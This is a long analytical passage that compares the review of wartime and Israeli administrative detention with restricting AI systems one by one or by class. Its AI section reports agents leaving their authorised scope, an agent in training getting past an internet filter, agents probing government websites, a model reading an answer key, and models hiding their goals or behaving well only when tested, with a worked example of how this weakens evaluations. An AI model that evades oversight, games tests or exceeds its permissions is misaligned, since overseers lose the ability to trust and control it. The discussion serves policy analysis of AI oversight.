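| Detainee present | No | Yes | Yes, except for secret evidence | Yes, except for secret evidence |
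| Help for detainee | None | An officer, for children and a few other groups | A soldier | An officer, and a private lawyer if he has one |
| Board could order release | No | No | No | No |
| Release recommended | About half to early 2006, later 12–15% | Just under 25%, later over 40% | Unclear | 69% by June 2016 |

Hearing the detainee is the best-supported explanation for the increase in releases. Bill attributes the rise in Iraq to the detainee's presence, the new evidence in his answers and the longer, scripted discussion of each case. But Stone also told members to concentrate on the present threat, which the file board may not have done, and violence in Iraq fell sharply during the same months. A man who had planted bombs for money was less dangerous once fewer people were paying for them. The rise from Saturday to Thursday each week among combat soldiers on the boards is the best evidence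 that hearings had an effect, because security in Iraq did not follow the same weekly pattern.

The file board normally had a majority of Iraqi civilians from outside the American chain of command, yet in 2007 it recommended release far less often than panels made up entirely of American soldiers. Those civilians were not neutral, since they worked for ministries of a government that was fighting the insurgents, and many detainees came from communities that distrusted that government. The comparison therefore shows that taking reviewers from outside the army is not enough, but it gives little evidence of what a secure and impartial judge would have done.

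Better files can lead to release or to continued internment. A fuller file would have exposed the feuding neighbour sooner, but the general sometimes kept a man interned because of extra information that units supplied after a board had recommended release.

Politics mattered most at Guantánamo. Worthington attributes the faster pace of 2016 to officials who knew that Obama's term was about to end. The executive order remained in force under Trump, with the same standard and the same kinds of officials on the boards, but clearances almost stopped. In Iraq, commanders and politicians could ask Stone for special releases, and he accepted more risk in these cases than the boards did. Detainees cannot rely on a review system for release when its results depend this much on who is in power.

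### Did the boards correct mistakes or confirm them?

Vogel defends the boards by arguing that reviews led to the transfer or release of the vast majority of people in American custody, saved money and made camps more orderly. Bill adds that the hearings were the main reason Camp Bucca became calmer, though the effect faded as men appeared before boards and stayed in the camp anyway. The strongest point in the boards' favour is that soldiers from combat units, after a few days of hearings, recommended freeing about two detainees in five.

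The same figure can be evidence against the system, because many of those men had already been kept interned after the lawyers' check and one or more file reviews, on evidence that had hardly changed. If the file board released 13% of a group at each six-monthly review, about 66% would still be interned after three reviews. If it released 40% each time, about 22% would be. The calculation makes the same simplifications as the earlier overstay model, but it gives an idea of how many people may have waited for a hearing that could have freed them earlier. Bill accepts that many people were interned too long "who did not deserve to be detained". His account of the file board resembles Wood's complaint about British reviews that repeated earlier decisions.

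The boards released some men who should have stayed in custody. Bill writes that some of them returned to the insurgency and killed coalition soldiers or Iraqis, but he gives no recapture rate. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a 40% release rate was too high or too low.

The data on Guantánamo are better, though they come from the detaining government. In early 2017 US intelligence agencies listed about 17% of all former detainees as confirmed to have returned to militant activity. For those who left after January 2009, when several agencies began to examine each case together, the figure was under 5%. Closer individual assessment may explain part of the gap, but the later group had also had less time to return to fighting. The agencies did not publish the evidence behind each name.

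## Administrative detention and the Unlawful Combatants Law in Israel

Israeli judges review detention without trial and can order the army to release a detainee, whereas the American boards could only recommend release. Israel has used administrative detention in the West Bank since it occupied the territory in 1967. Since 2002 it has also had a separate statute on "unlawful combatants", which it now uses mainly for people from Gaza. Israeli governments have long disputed that the Fourth Convention formally binds them in the occupied territories, but the Supreme Court interprets both systems in light of the Convention's internment rules.

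### A West Bank order, step by step

Military Order 1651, a security code that the army issued for the West Bank in 2009, lets a military commander detain a person for up to six months if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the security of the area or the public requires it. Suppose the electrician lived under this code, and an officer acting for the commander signed a six-month order on 1 March. The detention would run to the end of August. Officers usually sign these orders on the advice of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, and an order normally gives the reason in a sentence or two.

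A military judge must review the order within eight days, in a closed hearing that the electrician and his lawyer attend. The judge, who is himself an officer, may confirm, shorten or cancel it. If he accepts that disclosure would harm security, he examines the evidence without them, and they may get only a short unclassified summary. Either side can appeal to a military court of appeals. The electrician can then petition the Supreme Court, which hears such cases as the High Court of Justice.

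At the end of August the commander can sign another order for up to six months. A judge must review that one too, but there is no limit on the number of orders.

On paper, this timetable is better than Article 78's, which neither requires a judge nor sets a deadline in days. The main weakness is the use of secret evidence. Daphne Barak-Erez and Matthew Waxman, in *Secret Evidence and the Due Process of Terrorist Detentions* (2009), called Israel's approach "judicial management", in contrast to Britain's special advocates. The Israeli judge questions the security service on the detainee's behalf and then decides the case. But the detainee, who is the person most likely to know if an informer has a grudge, does not know who the informer is.

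Israeli citizens and residents of East Jerusalem come under a different law, passed in 1979. The defence minister signs detention orders under that law, a judge must see the detainee within 48 hours, and a further review follows within three months. The same security service can therefore meet a faster timetable, though for far fewer people.

### The 2002 law and the presumption from membership

In the 1990s Israel held a group of Lebanese men, hoping to exchange them for information about Ron Arad, an air force navigator missing since 1986. In 2000 the Supreme Court reversed its earlier ruling and held that the 1979 law did not permit detaining people who posed no threat themselves. Parliament responded in 2002 by passing the Incarceration of Unlawful Combatants Law.

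An unlawful combatant is someone who does not qualify as a prisoner of war and who has taken part in hostile acts against Israel "either directly or indirectly" or belongs to a force that commits them. This definition appears in *11,040 "Security" Inmates Are Held In Prisons Inside Israel*, a page by HaMoked, an Israeli organisation that gives Palestinians legal help.

Two presumptions make it easier to detain such a person. A member of a hostile force is presumed to be someone whose release would harm state security for as long as the force's hostile acts continue, unless he proves otherwise. The defence minister's statement that a force is committing such acts also counts as proof unless someone disproves it. If the electrician belonged to a militia, the state would only have to prove his membership, and he would then have to prove that his release would not harm state security. This resembles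 prisoner-of-war detention, but without a soldier's immunity from prosecution.

| | West Bank order | 2002 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A military commander | The chief of staff, or a senior officer acting for him |
| Length | Up to six months, renewable without limit | No end date |
| First hearing | Within eight days, before a military judge | Within 14 days before the war, now up to 40, before a civilian judge |
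| Later reviews | At every renewal | Every six months |
| Appeal | Military court of appeals, then a Supreme Court petition | Supreme Court |

In the West Bank, a detainee goes free unless someone signs a new order every six months. Under the 2002 Unlawful Combatants Law, detention continues unless a judge or the army ends it, so the detainee depends even more on the quality of the review.

#### A and B v State of Israel

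The Supreme Court ruled on the law in June 2008 in the case of two Gaza residents, A and B. The army had detained them in 2002 and 2003 under administrative orders. When Israel withdrew its troops from Gaza in 2005, its military legislation there lapsed, and the chief of staff issued new orders under the 2002 law. The state linked both men to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

Dorit Beinisch, then the court's president, held that unlawful combatants are civilians under the Fourth Convention and do not form a third category outside the Third and Fourth Conventions. Detention under the law therefore had to be based on the threat the individual posed. The state did not have to show that a member had fought, but a tenuous link to an organisation was not enough. The state needed clear and convincing evidence that his connection to the group, and his contribution to its hostilities in a broad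 sense, made him dangerous.

The state told the judges that it had not in practice relied on the presumption of danger, so they left open whether the presumption was valid. They upheld the law and dismissed both appeals.

The ruling brings the law much closer to the Convention than the statute's wording suggests. But "contribution" in a broad sense has no clear limit. It clearly covers a man who stores rockets and may cover one who keeps a militia's accounts, so a judge who wanted to defer to the army could do so. And because the presumption is still in the statute, a future government could ask a court to apply it.

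Much depends on what judges accept as a contribution, which outsiders usually cannot see. In December 2024 the army detained Hussam Abu Safiya, a paediatrician who ran Kamal Adwan Hospital in northern Gaza. On 16 June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected his appeal, allowing Israel to keep holding him without an indictment. JNS's *Israeli Supreme Court rejects challenge to detention of Gaza hospital chief* calls him a Hamas terrorist and cites a 2016 photograph of him in a Hamas uniform and social media posts that a research group says appeared to praise the October 2023 attack. In *Israeli Supreme Court rejects appeal against Palestinian doctor’s detention, lawyer says* (Altawell, 2026), his lawyer says the ruling contradicts the Geneva Conventions' special protection for medical staff. A photograph and some posts would hardly meet the 2008 test by themselves, since they show at most affiliation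 and sympathy. The judges may have seen much stronger secret evidence, but neither the public nor the doctor can know.

### Changes since October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, parliament passed temporary amendments that lengthened the law's time limits. According to Amnesty International in 2024, the army could at first hold someone for 45 days without a permanent order and for 75 days before bringing them before a judge. Parliament later shortened these periods. ABC Color's *Israel mantiene detenidos a 1.287 gazatíes sin juicio penal ordinario* (2026) lists the newer limits as 25 days for the permanent order, 40 days for judicial review and 25 days without access to a lawyer.

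Even the shortened limits exceed the two weeks Pejic proposed and are hard to reconcile with the minimum-time standard in the Čelebići case. A detainee from Gaza can spend 25 days without seeing a lawyer and another 15 before he sees a judge. Hearings take place by video, and the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (PCATI), a rights group, objects that this keeps judges from reliably assessing a detainee's physical and mental state.

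PCATI and four other organisations challenged the amendments in February 2024. On 17 June 2026 the High Court ordered the state to explain why it should not cancel or amend the 40-day limit and the 30-day limit for minors, and gave it until 19 July to respond. The Jerusalem Post's *State ordered to justify delay in detainee court appearances* reports that, according to the state, an earlier draft of the latest amendment would have cut the limits to 33 and 25 days, but the government dropped the cuts because of war with Iran and renewed ground operations in Lebanon. The state also argued that the number of detainees was still "exceptional and very significant".

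The state's own figures weaken that argument. In late April the army and the Prison Service held 1,358 people under the law, but only 26 of them were on temporary orders. Over the previous four months the army had issued about 141 new temporary orders, or roughly eight a week. The 1,332 people on permanent orders do need about 50 six-monthly reviews a week. But the number of first hearings depends on the number of new detainees, and eight a week does not explain a wait of 40 days. The state's better argument is that a new war could bring in thousands of people at once, but the state could prepare for that with a power to extend the limits if it happened.

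PCATI also argues that the amendments should have expired when the ceasefire in Gaza took effect on 10 October 2025. The Yeshiva World's *Israel Holds 1,287 Gazans Without Charge Under “Illegal Combatants” Law* reports official data showing that the army detained at least 41 more people from Gaza under the law between that date and early January.

### How many people Israel holds

B'Tselem's *detainees and prisoners*, a page by another Israeli rights group, reproduces the Prison Service's own monthly counts.

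| Date | Administrative detention | 2002 law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2023 | 1,310 | No figure |
| 31 December 2024 | 3,327 | 1,881 |
| 30 September 2025 | 3,521 | 2,674 |
| 31 October 2025 | 3,365 | 1,170 |
| 31 December 2025 | 3,375 | 1,235 |

The figures omit people in army camps. The number in administrative detention had already more than doubled before the war, from 485 in January 2022 to 1,064 in May 2023. The 2002 law was almost unused before October 2023, and the Prison Service had reported holding nobody under it in most months since 2018.

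Later figures show administrative detention falling slightly. WAFA, the Palestinian news agency, reported over 3,532 detainees in early April 2026. Palestinian prisoners' groups counted 3,244 in early July and, according to Libnanews' *Palestinian prisoners*, 3,101 on 6 October. The Prison Service held more than 1,300 people under the 2002 law on 2 August 2026, according to HaMoked data cited by the IHL Centre, a legal research group. The Prison Service confirmed to the UN human rights office that its prisons held over 9,200 Palestinians in total in October, according to TRT Haber's *BM*.

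The largest drop in the number of people held under the 2002 law came in October 2025, when about 1,500 of them left the prisons within a month. Under the ceasefire agreement, Israel freed about 1,700 detainees from Gaza in return for the hostages Hamas held. Israel could reasonably accept a greater risk to bring its hostages home, so the exchange does not prove that the detainees were harmless or that Israel had held them as bargaining chips. But the exchange freed more people in a few days than reviews did in months. From late December 2025 to late April 2026, Israel released about 114 of the roughly 1,300 people held under the law. At that rate, the average detainee would wait nearly four years for release.

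#### Who the detainees are

The Prison Service also records each detainee's organisation. Its figures for the end of 2025, reported in Sama News' *إحصائية إسرائيلية تكشف خريطة الأسرى في السجون*, list 1,016 of the people held under the 2002 law as affiliated with Hamas, smaller numbers with Islamic Jihad and Hezbollah, and 112, about one in eleven, with no defined affiliation. The law does not require membership, so the state may have evidence that these 112 people took part in attacks, but a presumption based on membership would have no basis in their cases.

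The largest group of administrative detainees was affiliated with Fatah (1,807 people), compared with 766 adults affiliated with Hamas. Fatah runs the Palestinian Authority, which has cooperated with Israel's army on security, so membership is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous. The army must have relied on other information in those cases, and that information is usually secret. Detainees with no affiliation included 158 minors.

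Children are also being held longer. The number of minors held in administrative detention for more than a year rose from six in March 2025 to 50 in March 2026, according to Prison Service data obtained by the Israeli group Parents Against Child Detention. The figures appear in Kayhan's *Palestinian Minors in Israeli Detention Rise 85% in One Year*. Kayhan is a hard-line Iranian newspaper very hostile to Israel, but it relied here on a report in the Times of Israel.

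### What the judges do with the cases

Shiri Krebs, a legal scholar and former adviser in the chambers of the Supreme Court's president, studied the court's published decisions on administrative detention from 2000 to 2010 for *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy* (2012). She also interviewed people involved in such cases. The court decided 322 cases in that period and never ordered a release or rejected the secret evidence.

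Chance does not easily explain the absence of release orders in 322 cases. If the judges had ordered release in just 1% of cases, the probability of finding none would be about 4%.

But Krebs found that formal rulings were a poor measure of the judges' influence. In closed session, the judges read the secret file and questioned the security service, and sometimes showed the state's lawyers that they were uneasy. The state might then offer to shorten an order or not to renew it, and the detainee would withdraw his petition. The court's review therefore led to some releases that no judge ordered. These bargains also make the decided cases misleading, because the state settles the ones it fears losing and takes the rest to judgment.

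This informal review has drawbacks. A detainee must decide whether to accept an offer without knowing how strong the evidence against him is. Because the court gives no ruling, he gets no finding that the state was wrong to hold him, later detainees have no precedent to rely on, and the security service never has to admit a mistake.

Hunger strikes have produced similar deals. In February 2012 Khader Adnan, a member of Islamic Jihad, ended a 66-day strike after the state agreed, without a court order, not to renew his detention. The deal came just before the Supreme Court was due to hear his petition.

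Military judges review every administrative detention order but rarely cancel one. B'Tselem reported that between January 2015 and July 2017 the army issued 3,909 orders, of which 2,441 were renewals, and that military courts cancelled 48, or 1.2%. This figure leaves out orders that judges shortened, so it understates their effect, but the commander's decision nearly always stands. Many detainees seem to have reached the same conclusion, and hundreds boycotted the reviewing courts for the first six months of 2022.

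### Renewal without limit

Israel defends the system by arguing that some threats come to light only through informers or intercepted calls, that a trial would expose the source, and that release might lead to deaths. At each renewal, judges see the whole file, including the part withheld from the detainee. The Supreme Court accepts Israel's reasoning but requires stronger justification as the detention gets longer. The Convention sets no maximum length of detention.

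Critics argue that secrecy and unlimited renewal together leave a person with no way out. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) objects that Israel can extend detention any number of times and has used the measure to keep Palestinian journalists in prison since October 2023. WAFA's list of those held also includes students, lawyers, members of parliament and relatives of Palestinians whom Israel has killed or imprisoned. Such lists explain why outsiders want to see evidence before accepting the army's word, although they do not prove that any particular person was harmless.

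The Prison Service has published how long people stay. Israel Prison Service's *Response under the Freedom of Information Act regarding Palestinian Administrative Detainees* (2025), which answered a request from HaMoked, gives the position in July 2025:

| Time held so far | Detainees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | 992 | 28% |
| Six months to a year | 800 | 23% |
| One to two years | 1,513 | 43% |
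| Two years or more | 216 | 6% |

Since one order lasts six months at most, at least 72% of these people had had their detention renewed. Nearly half had been detained for more than a year. A single-day count overstates the length of a typical detention, because people held longer are more likely to be counted. But the figures include only time served so far, and many of these people would be held longer.

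Administrative detention can also begin when a criminal sentence ends. In July 2026, a family went to a checkpoint to meet a 32-year-old man from near Nablus who had finished more than 12 years in prison, and learned from his lawyer that the army had just issued a six-month detention order against him. The Palestinian Prisoner Society, which reported the case to Abu Samra and Altawell (2026), counts more than 20,000 new and renewed orders since the war began, about 600 a month. Such an order may rest on new intelligence that a prisoner plans to rejoin an armed group, but if it rests on the offence for which he has already served his sentence, it adds punishment that no court imposed.

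Ending renewals after a fixed period, such as two years, would force the state to prosecute detainees or release them. It would also free a few dangerous people whom the state cannot try without losing a source. A less drastic reform would require the army to produce new evidence for each renewal after the first year. That would address the problem Bill described in Iraq, where each board read nearly the same file as the one before.

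### Prisons inside Israel and the ban on Red Cross visits

Ofer Prison is in the West Bank, but Israel holds most of these detainees in its own territory, which HaMoked calls a blatant violation of the Fourth Convention. Article 49 bans deportation from occupied territory, and Article 76 requires people accused or convicted of offences to be held there. Israel's Supreme Court rejected challenges in 1988 and 2010, relying on Israeli legislation that allows the practice. In the 1988 case, the majority also read Article 49 as aimed at mass deportations like those the Nazis carried out. That reading is very difficult to accept because the article prohibits "individual or mass" forcible transfers. Families need an Israeli permit to visit detainees held in Israel.

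Since October 2023, the Israeli government has barred the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) from visiting detainees and stopped giving it their names. JNS's *Red Cross visits to imprisoned terrorists slated to resume* reports that the Shin Bet feared ICRC staff could pass information to prisoners. Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister, credited harsher prison conditions with part of the fall in serious attacks in the West Bank and Jerusalem, from 231 in 2024 to 54 in 2025. The ban on visits cannot explain that fall, because it was in force throughout both years.

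The government also tied the ban to the hostages in Gaza, whom Hamas did not let the ICRC see, and in October 2025 the High Court left the ban in place for that reason. But the duty to admit delegates under Article 143 does not depend on what the enemy does, and a detainee from Tulkarm had no influence over Hamas. The argument also lost its factual basis when the last hostage's body was returned in January 2026. On 3 June the court ruled the ban unlawful. *Israel's top court lifts ban on Red Cross visits to jailed Palestinians* (The National, 2026) reports that Justice Daphne Barak-Erez, who as a professor had co-written the article on secret evidence, criticised the state for asking for more than 25 extensions without offering a coherent legal basis.

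A month after the ruling, the Prison Service issued a temporary order that limited the ICRC to 20 prisoners a year at each facility. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which had brought the case, asked the court in August to hold the government in contempt. It argued that with so few interviews, guards could easily work out who had complained. The government replied that new security requirements justified the limit (Sharon, *High Court gives government 2 weeks to specify terms*). In late October the ICRC confirmed that it had received a list of names. Yohanan describes the list in *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list* as the first complete information on detainees from Gaza since the war began. Visits had still not resumed by 2 November.

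The UN human rights office has verified that at least 93 Palestinians have died in Israeli custody since October 2023. Two Palestinian prisoners' groups reported in December 2026 that one of the dead was Basem Omeir, a father of two from Tulkarm whom Israel had held in administrative detention since December 2024. They say he had scabies and that the prison refused to treat him. His lawyer learned of his death while following up on a Supreme Court petition against his detention, according to Anews' *Palestinian detainee dies in Israeli prison after being denied scabies treatment* (2026). Regular ICRC visits might have alerted someone to his condition before the petition was heard.

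### Settlers and equal treatment

Israel has also used administrative detention against Jewish settlers suspected of attacking Palestinians, though only a handful at a time. In November 2024 the defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that he would stop using it against settlers. He argued that they lived under constant threat of Palestinian attack, and that the authorities could prosecute offenders or take milder preventive steps. The measure remained available against other Israelis. In July 2025 the Prison Service counted 43 residents of Israel and 40 of East Jerusalem among its Palestinian administrative detainees.

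The Shin Bet turned to orders that keep violent settlers out of the West Bank. Kayhan reports that Katz refused to extend one of these orders against a man accused of a serious assault on a Palestinian, although the area's commanding general had asked him to. It also reports that some Israeli security officials believe ending administrative detention for settlers has contributed to the rise in settler violence.

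The Fourth Convention offers Palestinians little protection against this inequality, because it bans adverse distinction among protected persons, and Israeli settlers in Israel's hands are not protected persons. The stronger objections rest on the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees equality before the law, and on the Convention's requirement that internment be necessary. If prosecution or a ban from an area is enough for a settler whom the Shin Bet considers violent, the army should have to explain why neither would be enough for a Palestinian suspected of similar conduct.

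The difficulty of enforcing a restriction order could sometimes justify detention instead. A settler barred from the West Bank can live in Israel, where the police can find him, while a member of an armed cell in a refugee camp may be able to ignore any order that the army does not enforce with a raid. That argument is much weaker for a student in a village that Israeli soldiers patrol every day. The army would have to make it case by case, as the 2008 ruling requires for detention itself.

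## Restricting AI systems one by one or by class

In 1939 Britain first sorted its German and Austrian residents by nationality and then examined them one at a time. Governments and AI companies can likewise restrict every AI system in a class, or restrict a particular system because of evidence about it. Current rules combine the two methods, and the differences between software and people change the arguments for each method.

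### Models, copies and agents

An AI model is a program that developers produce by training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on examples and practice tasks. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run thousands of copies of the model, called instances, at the same time. All copies have the same weights, so they differ mainly in the text and instructions they receive. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task in many steps with little human help. A deployment is a model as a company offers it to certain users, with particular tools, instructions and monitoring.

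A developer can restrict a model by not releasing it, offering it only to vetted customers, cutting off its internet access, pausing it or deleting its weights. Regulators can require such steps or impose lighter duties, such as testing and reporting. Only the heavier measures resemble internment. Giving vetted customers monitored access is closer to assigned residence, and a duty to report is closer to making enemy nationals register with the police.

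No published work appears to compare restricting AI systems with wartime internment, so no critic has tested the comparison. The closest work is *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), which considers what US law should do if some future AI systems qualified as persons. It likens switching such a system off, with its weights and current state saved, to quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention. These are good parallels when an official has time to examine one case and a court is open. States wrote the law of internment for captors who hold many people, know little about them and fear the consequences of a mistake. A regulator who must judge many new models with unreliable tests is in a similar position.

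### Restriction by class

Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, concerns general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger. The European Commission presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. This count measures the size of the training but not how the model behaves. It is useful because more training has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the count before training ends.

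The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. The burden of proof is on the developer, much as Israel's 2002 law puts it on a member of a hostile force. But the consequences are far milder. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If a harmless model falls into the class, its developer does some unnecessary work, but customers can go on using it.

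Developers also set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called High and Critical for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and each level requires certain safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

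Under a capability threshold, testers examine a particular model only to find out which class it belongs to, much as a tribunal decides a doubtful captive's status. Once testers have established what Astra can do, the safeguards apply whether or not it has ever tried to do harm. Both systems also take precautions in cases of doubt, though one protects the captive and the other protects everyone else. The Third Convention protects a captive as a prisoner of war until the tribunal decides, and in February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

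### Restriction by system

Later in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. An agent would leave its scope if, for example, its user told it to repair one program and it also changed the settings of another. Such test results are evidence of how a particular model tends to act, so they are much closer to the ground for interning the electrician than a count of training operations is. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. A rule based on training computation would probably have put both models in the same class, although OpenAI held one back because of its test results.

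One system's conduct can also lead to restrictions on others. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI restricted a whole group of models because of what some of them had done. An army that interned a village because one villager had cut a telephone wire would be breaking the law. Whether the same objection applies to OpenAI's pause depends on how much one AI system's conduct reveals about another's.

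### Which individual?

When an army arrests an electrician, it learns almost nothing about his brother. But if one copy of a model breaks a rule, every other copy has the weights that produced the behaviour. Restricting every copy is therefore quite different from the collective internment that the Čelebići judges condemned, where the prisoners had little in common except their ethnic background.

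Copies can still behave differently, because behaviour also depends on what has happened to a copy since it started. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights Google has published, without altering the model in any other way. The model expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules. For example, the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They call their results preliminary, and they tested one fairly small model. But they make a good practical point that most safety tests use fresh copies, which may behave better than a copy that has failed at the same task for six hours. They suggest giving models a history of success or failure before testing them.

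For an AI system, "the individual" could be the model, one of its deployments, or a single run (one copy working on one task), and each choice fits a different kind of evidence.

| Unit | Evidence that points to it | Restriction that fits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Copies break the same rule in many settings | Withhold or withdraw the model | Stops harmless uses too |
| Deployment | Copies misbehave only with a certain tool or kind of user | Remove the tool or limit the users | Other deployments may have the same fault |
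| Run | One copy goes wrong after a long or unusual task | Stop that run | Another copy may do the same when it gets a similar task |

Stopping a single run usually does too little, because a model has so many runs. Suppose that one run in 100,000 ends in a serious breach. A developer that tests 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no breach. If customers then start a million runs a day, the model will cause about ten breaches daily. No review body would intern a person who had a one-in-100,000 chance of doing something terrible on a given day, because the risk would be negligible.

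Alexander and Simon doubt that today's language models have the persistent identity that personhood requires, since a model runs as billions of short-lived, overlapping copies. They think identity could be easier to establish for some robots, such as one whose hardware holds all its memory and has no backup. Identity matters for holding a system responsible for what it did, because an offender can be punished only if it still exists. Internment requires only a prediction of future conduct, so the relevant unit is whichever one best predicts that conduct. For most current systems, that is the model together with the tools and instructions of a particular deployment.

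Retraining complicates this answer because it produces new weights, and evidence about the old ones may no longer apply. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold helps to settle who has legal duties, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of further training removed Gemma's frustration when users rejected its answers. A developer could therefore fix or introduce a dangerous tendency with far less computation than the threshold.

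### Capability and intent

Capability thresholds are based on what a model could do, not what it probably would do. This looks like the mistake of interning every enemy radar engineer without asking which ones would help the enemy.

There are good reasons to give capability more weight for AI systems than for people. A model's refusal to help is easier to overcome than an engineer's, because a user may get round it by rephrasing the request, and someone who steals the weights can train it away. A highly capable model is therefore dangerous in the wrong hands even if it has no harmful tendencies of its own.

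The other reason concerns the model's own goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if its goals conflict at least partly with human ones, it can think strategically, and it has at least moderate power to act in the world. Capability tests can measure strategic thinking and power but not the conflict of goals. Salib and Goldstein expect this conflict by default, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the goals people want.

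If they are right, the presumption about capable AI systems would resemble the one about soldiers, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A soldier's duty to fight is written into his country's law, while the goals of future AI systems have to be forecast. Someone who thinks most capable models will have harmless goals will see the class as closer to the enemy nationals of 1939, few of whom were dangerous. Much of the disagreement about class rules is about what share of the class is dangerous, which also decided the example of 100,000 enemy nationals.

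### The developer as captor

The army that arrests the electrician also collects the evidence, keeps the file and appoints the reviewers. Similarly, an AI developer usually designs the tests, decides what counts as passing and chooses how much to publish. The public learned that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report, and could not check whether the decision was too strict or too lenient. Reviewers from outside the company would help for the same reason Group Captain Wood wanted reviewers from outside the chain of command.

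A captor and a developer usually err in opposite directions. An army that holds a harmless man suffers little from the mistake, but blames itself if it frees a saboteur. A developer loses revenue for every week it holds back a safe model, while much of the harm from releasing a dangerous one would fall on other people. Internment review is designed for authorities that are too ready to detain, so a regulator that simply copied it would guard against the wrong error. An outside reviewer of AI systems mainly needs the power to stop a release.

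Salib and Goldstein describe an opposite pressure. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to switch off or retrain the first system. The same company may keep a flawed model on sale while the model makes money, then delete it without hesitation when a better one is ready. Of these, only the continued sale endangers the public, but the deletion matters if the model has interests of its own.

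Unlike a state that interns a civilian, the developer also made the system and can change it. The Convention requires a state to use a milder measure if one would be enough, and for an AI system that measure may be retraining. The ability to retrain weakens any developer's argument that it had to either release a dangerous model or abandon it.

### The case for judging each system

Testers can learn far more about a model than the officer who screens the electrician can learn about him. They can put copies through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and compare the results. Jhaveri and colleagues, for instance, gave two versions of a model identical conversation histories, so that any difference in conduct had to come from the training. Complete logs record what an agent did, so nobody needs an informer. The army's usual excuse, that it had no time or means to find out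 about individuals, is therefore much less convincing when the individuals are AI systems.

Class thresholds also put some systems in the wrong category. As training methods improve, a model below the AI Act's threshold today may be able to do what only much larger models could do a few years ago. A large model that is good at translation but bad at everything dangerous falls above the threshold. The Commission can adjust the figure, but any single number will lead to both kinds of error.

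Restrictions that depend on how a model behaves give its developer a commercial reason to make it safer. Heavy restrictions on every model above a certain size, whatever its record, don't, because making a large model safer does not ease them. The Convention gives internees a similar incentive on paper, because they must be released once they are no longer a threat.

All these arguments depend on tests that can tell safe systems from dangerous ones, and a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models appeared to hide their goals during safety evaluations and to behave as their trainers wanted only when they were being tested. Army reviewers have a similar problem with the electrician, whose good conduct in the camp may not show how he would behave after release. But he cannot make the officers mistake the camp for the outside world,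 whereas a model that detects a test can make its behaviour there look like its behaviour in ordinary use.

### An illustration: a test that dangerous models can recognise

In an invented example, a regulator thinks 10% of new models are dangerous, and 95% of the safe ones pass a test. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and 855 of the safe ones pass.

If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, 20 dangerous models still pass, and a model that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being dangerous, or about 2%. Suppose instead that many dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 20%. Then 80 pass, and the chance rises to 80 in 935, or about 9%.

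| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 2% | 64% |
| 50% | About 6% | 53% |
| 20% | About 9% | 31% |
| 0% | About 10.5% | 0% |

In the 20% case, a pass barely changes the regulator's initial risk estimate of 10%. If every dangerous model detects the test and passes, only safe models fail, so a pass is very slight evidence of danger. A fail is still useful in the 20% case because it triples the estimated risk.

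Repeating the test, like having the same officer reread an internment file 13 times a year, helps less than one might expect. If four tests each caught 20% of dangerous models and their errors were independent, the risk after four passes would be about 5%. But a model that detected the first test will probably detect the others, so the true figure would be closer to 9%.

The regulator must also decide whether to restrict the models that pass. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, restricting every model that passes would restrict about 43 safe models for each dangerous one. If it catches only 20%, the ratio falls to about 11 to one, so a less reliable test strengthens the case for restricting the whole class. The case is weaker if dangerous models are rarer. If the regulator thought that only 1% of models were dangerous, restricting everything that passed the test that catches 20%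 would restrict about 118 safe models for each dangerous one.

The example assumes that the regulator knows how many dangerous models the test catches, but this is the hardest figure to find out when models can recognise the test. If no model fails, it could be because they are all safe or because the dangerous ones recognised the test.

### The case for class rules

A class rule can take effect before there is a system to assess. A system can be judged by its conduct only after developers build and run it, and running it may be the dangerous part. The OpenAI agent that got past its internet filter did so during training, before any decision about release. By contrast, the army holds the electrician in custody while it investigates him, so the investigation does not give him a chance to blow up another transformer.

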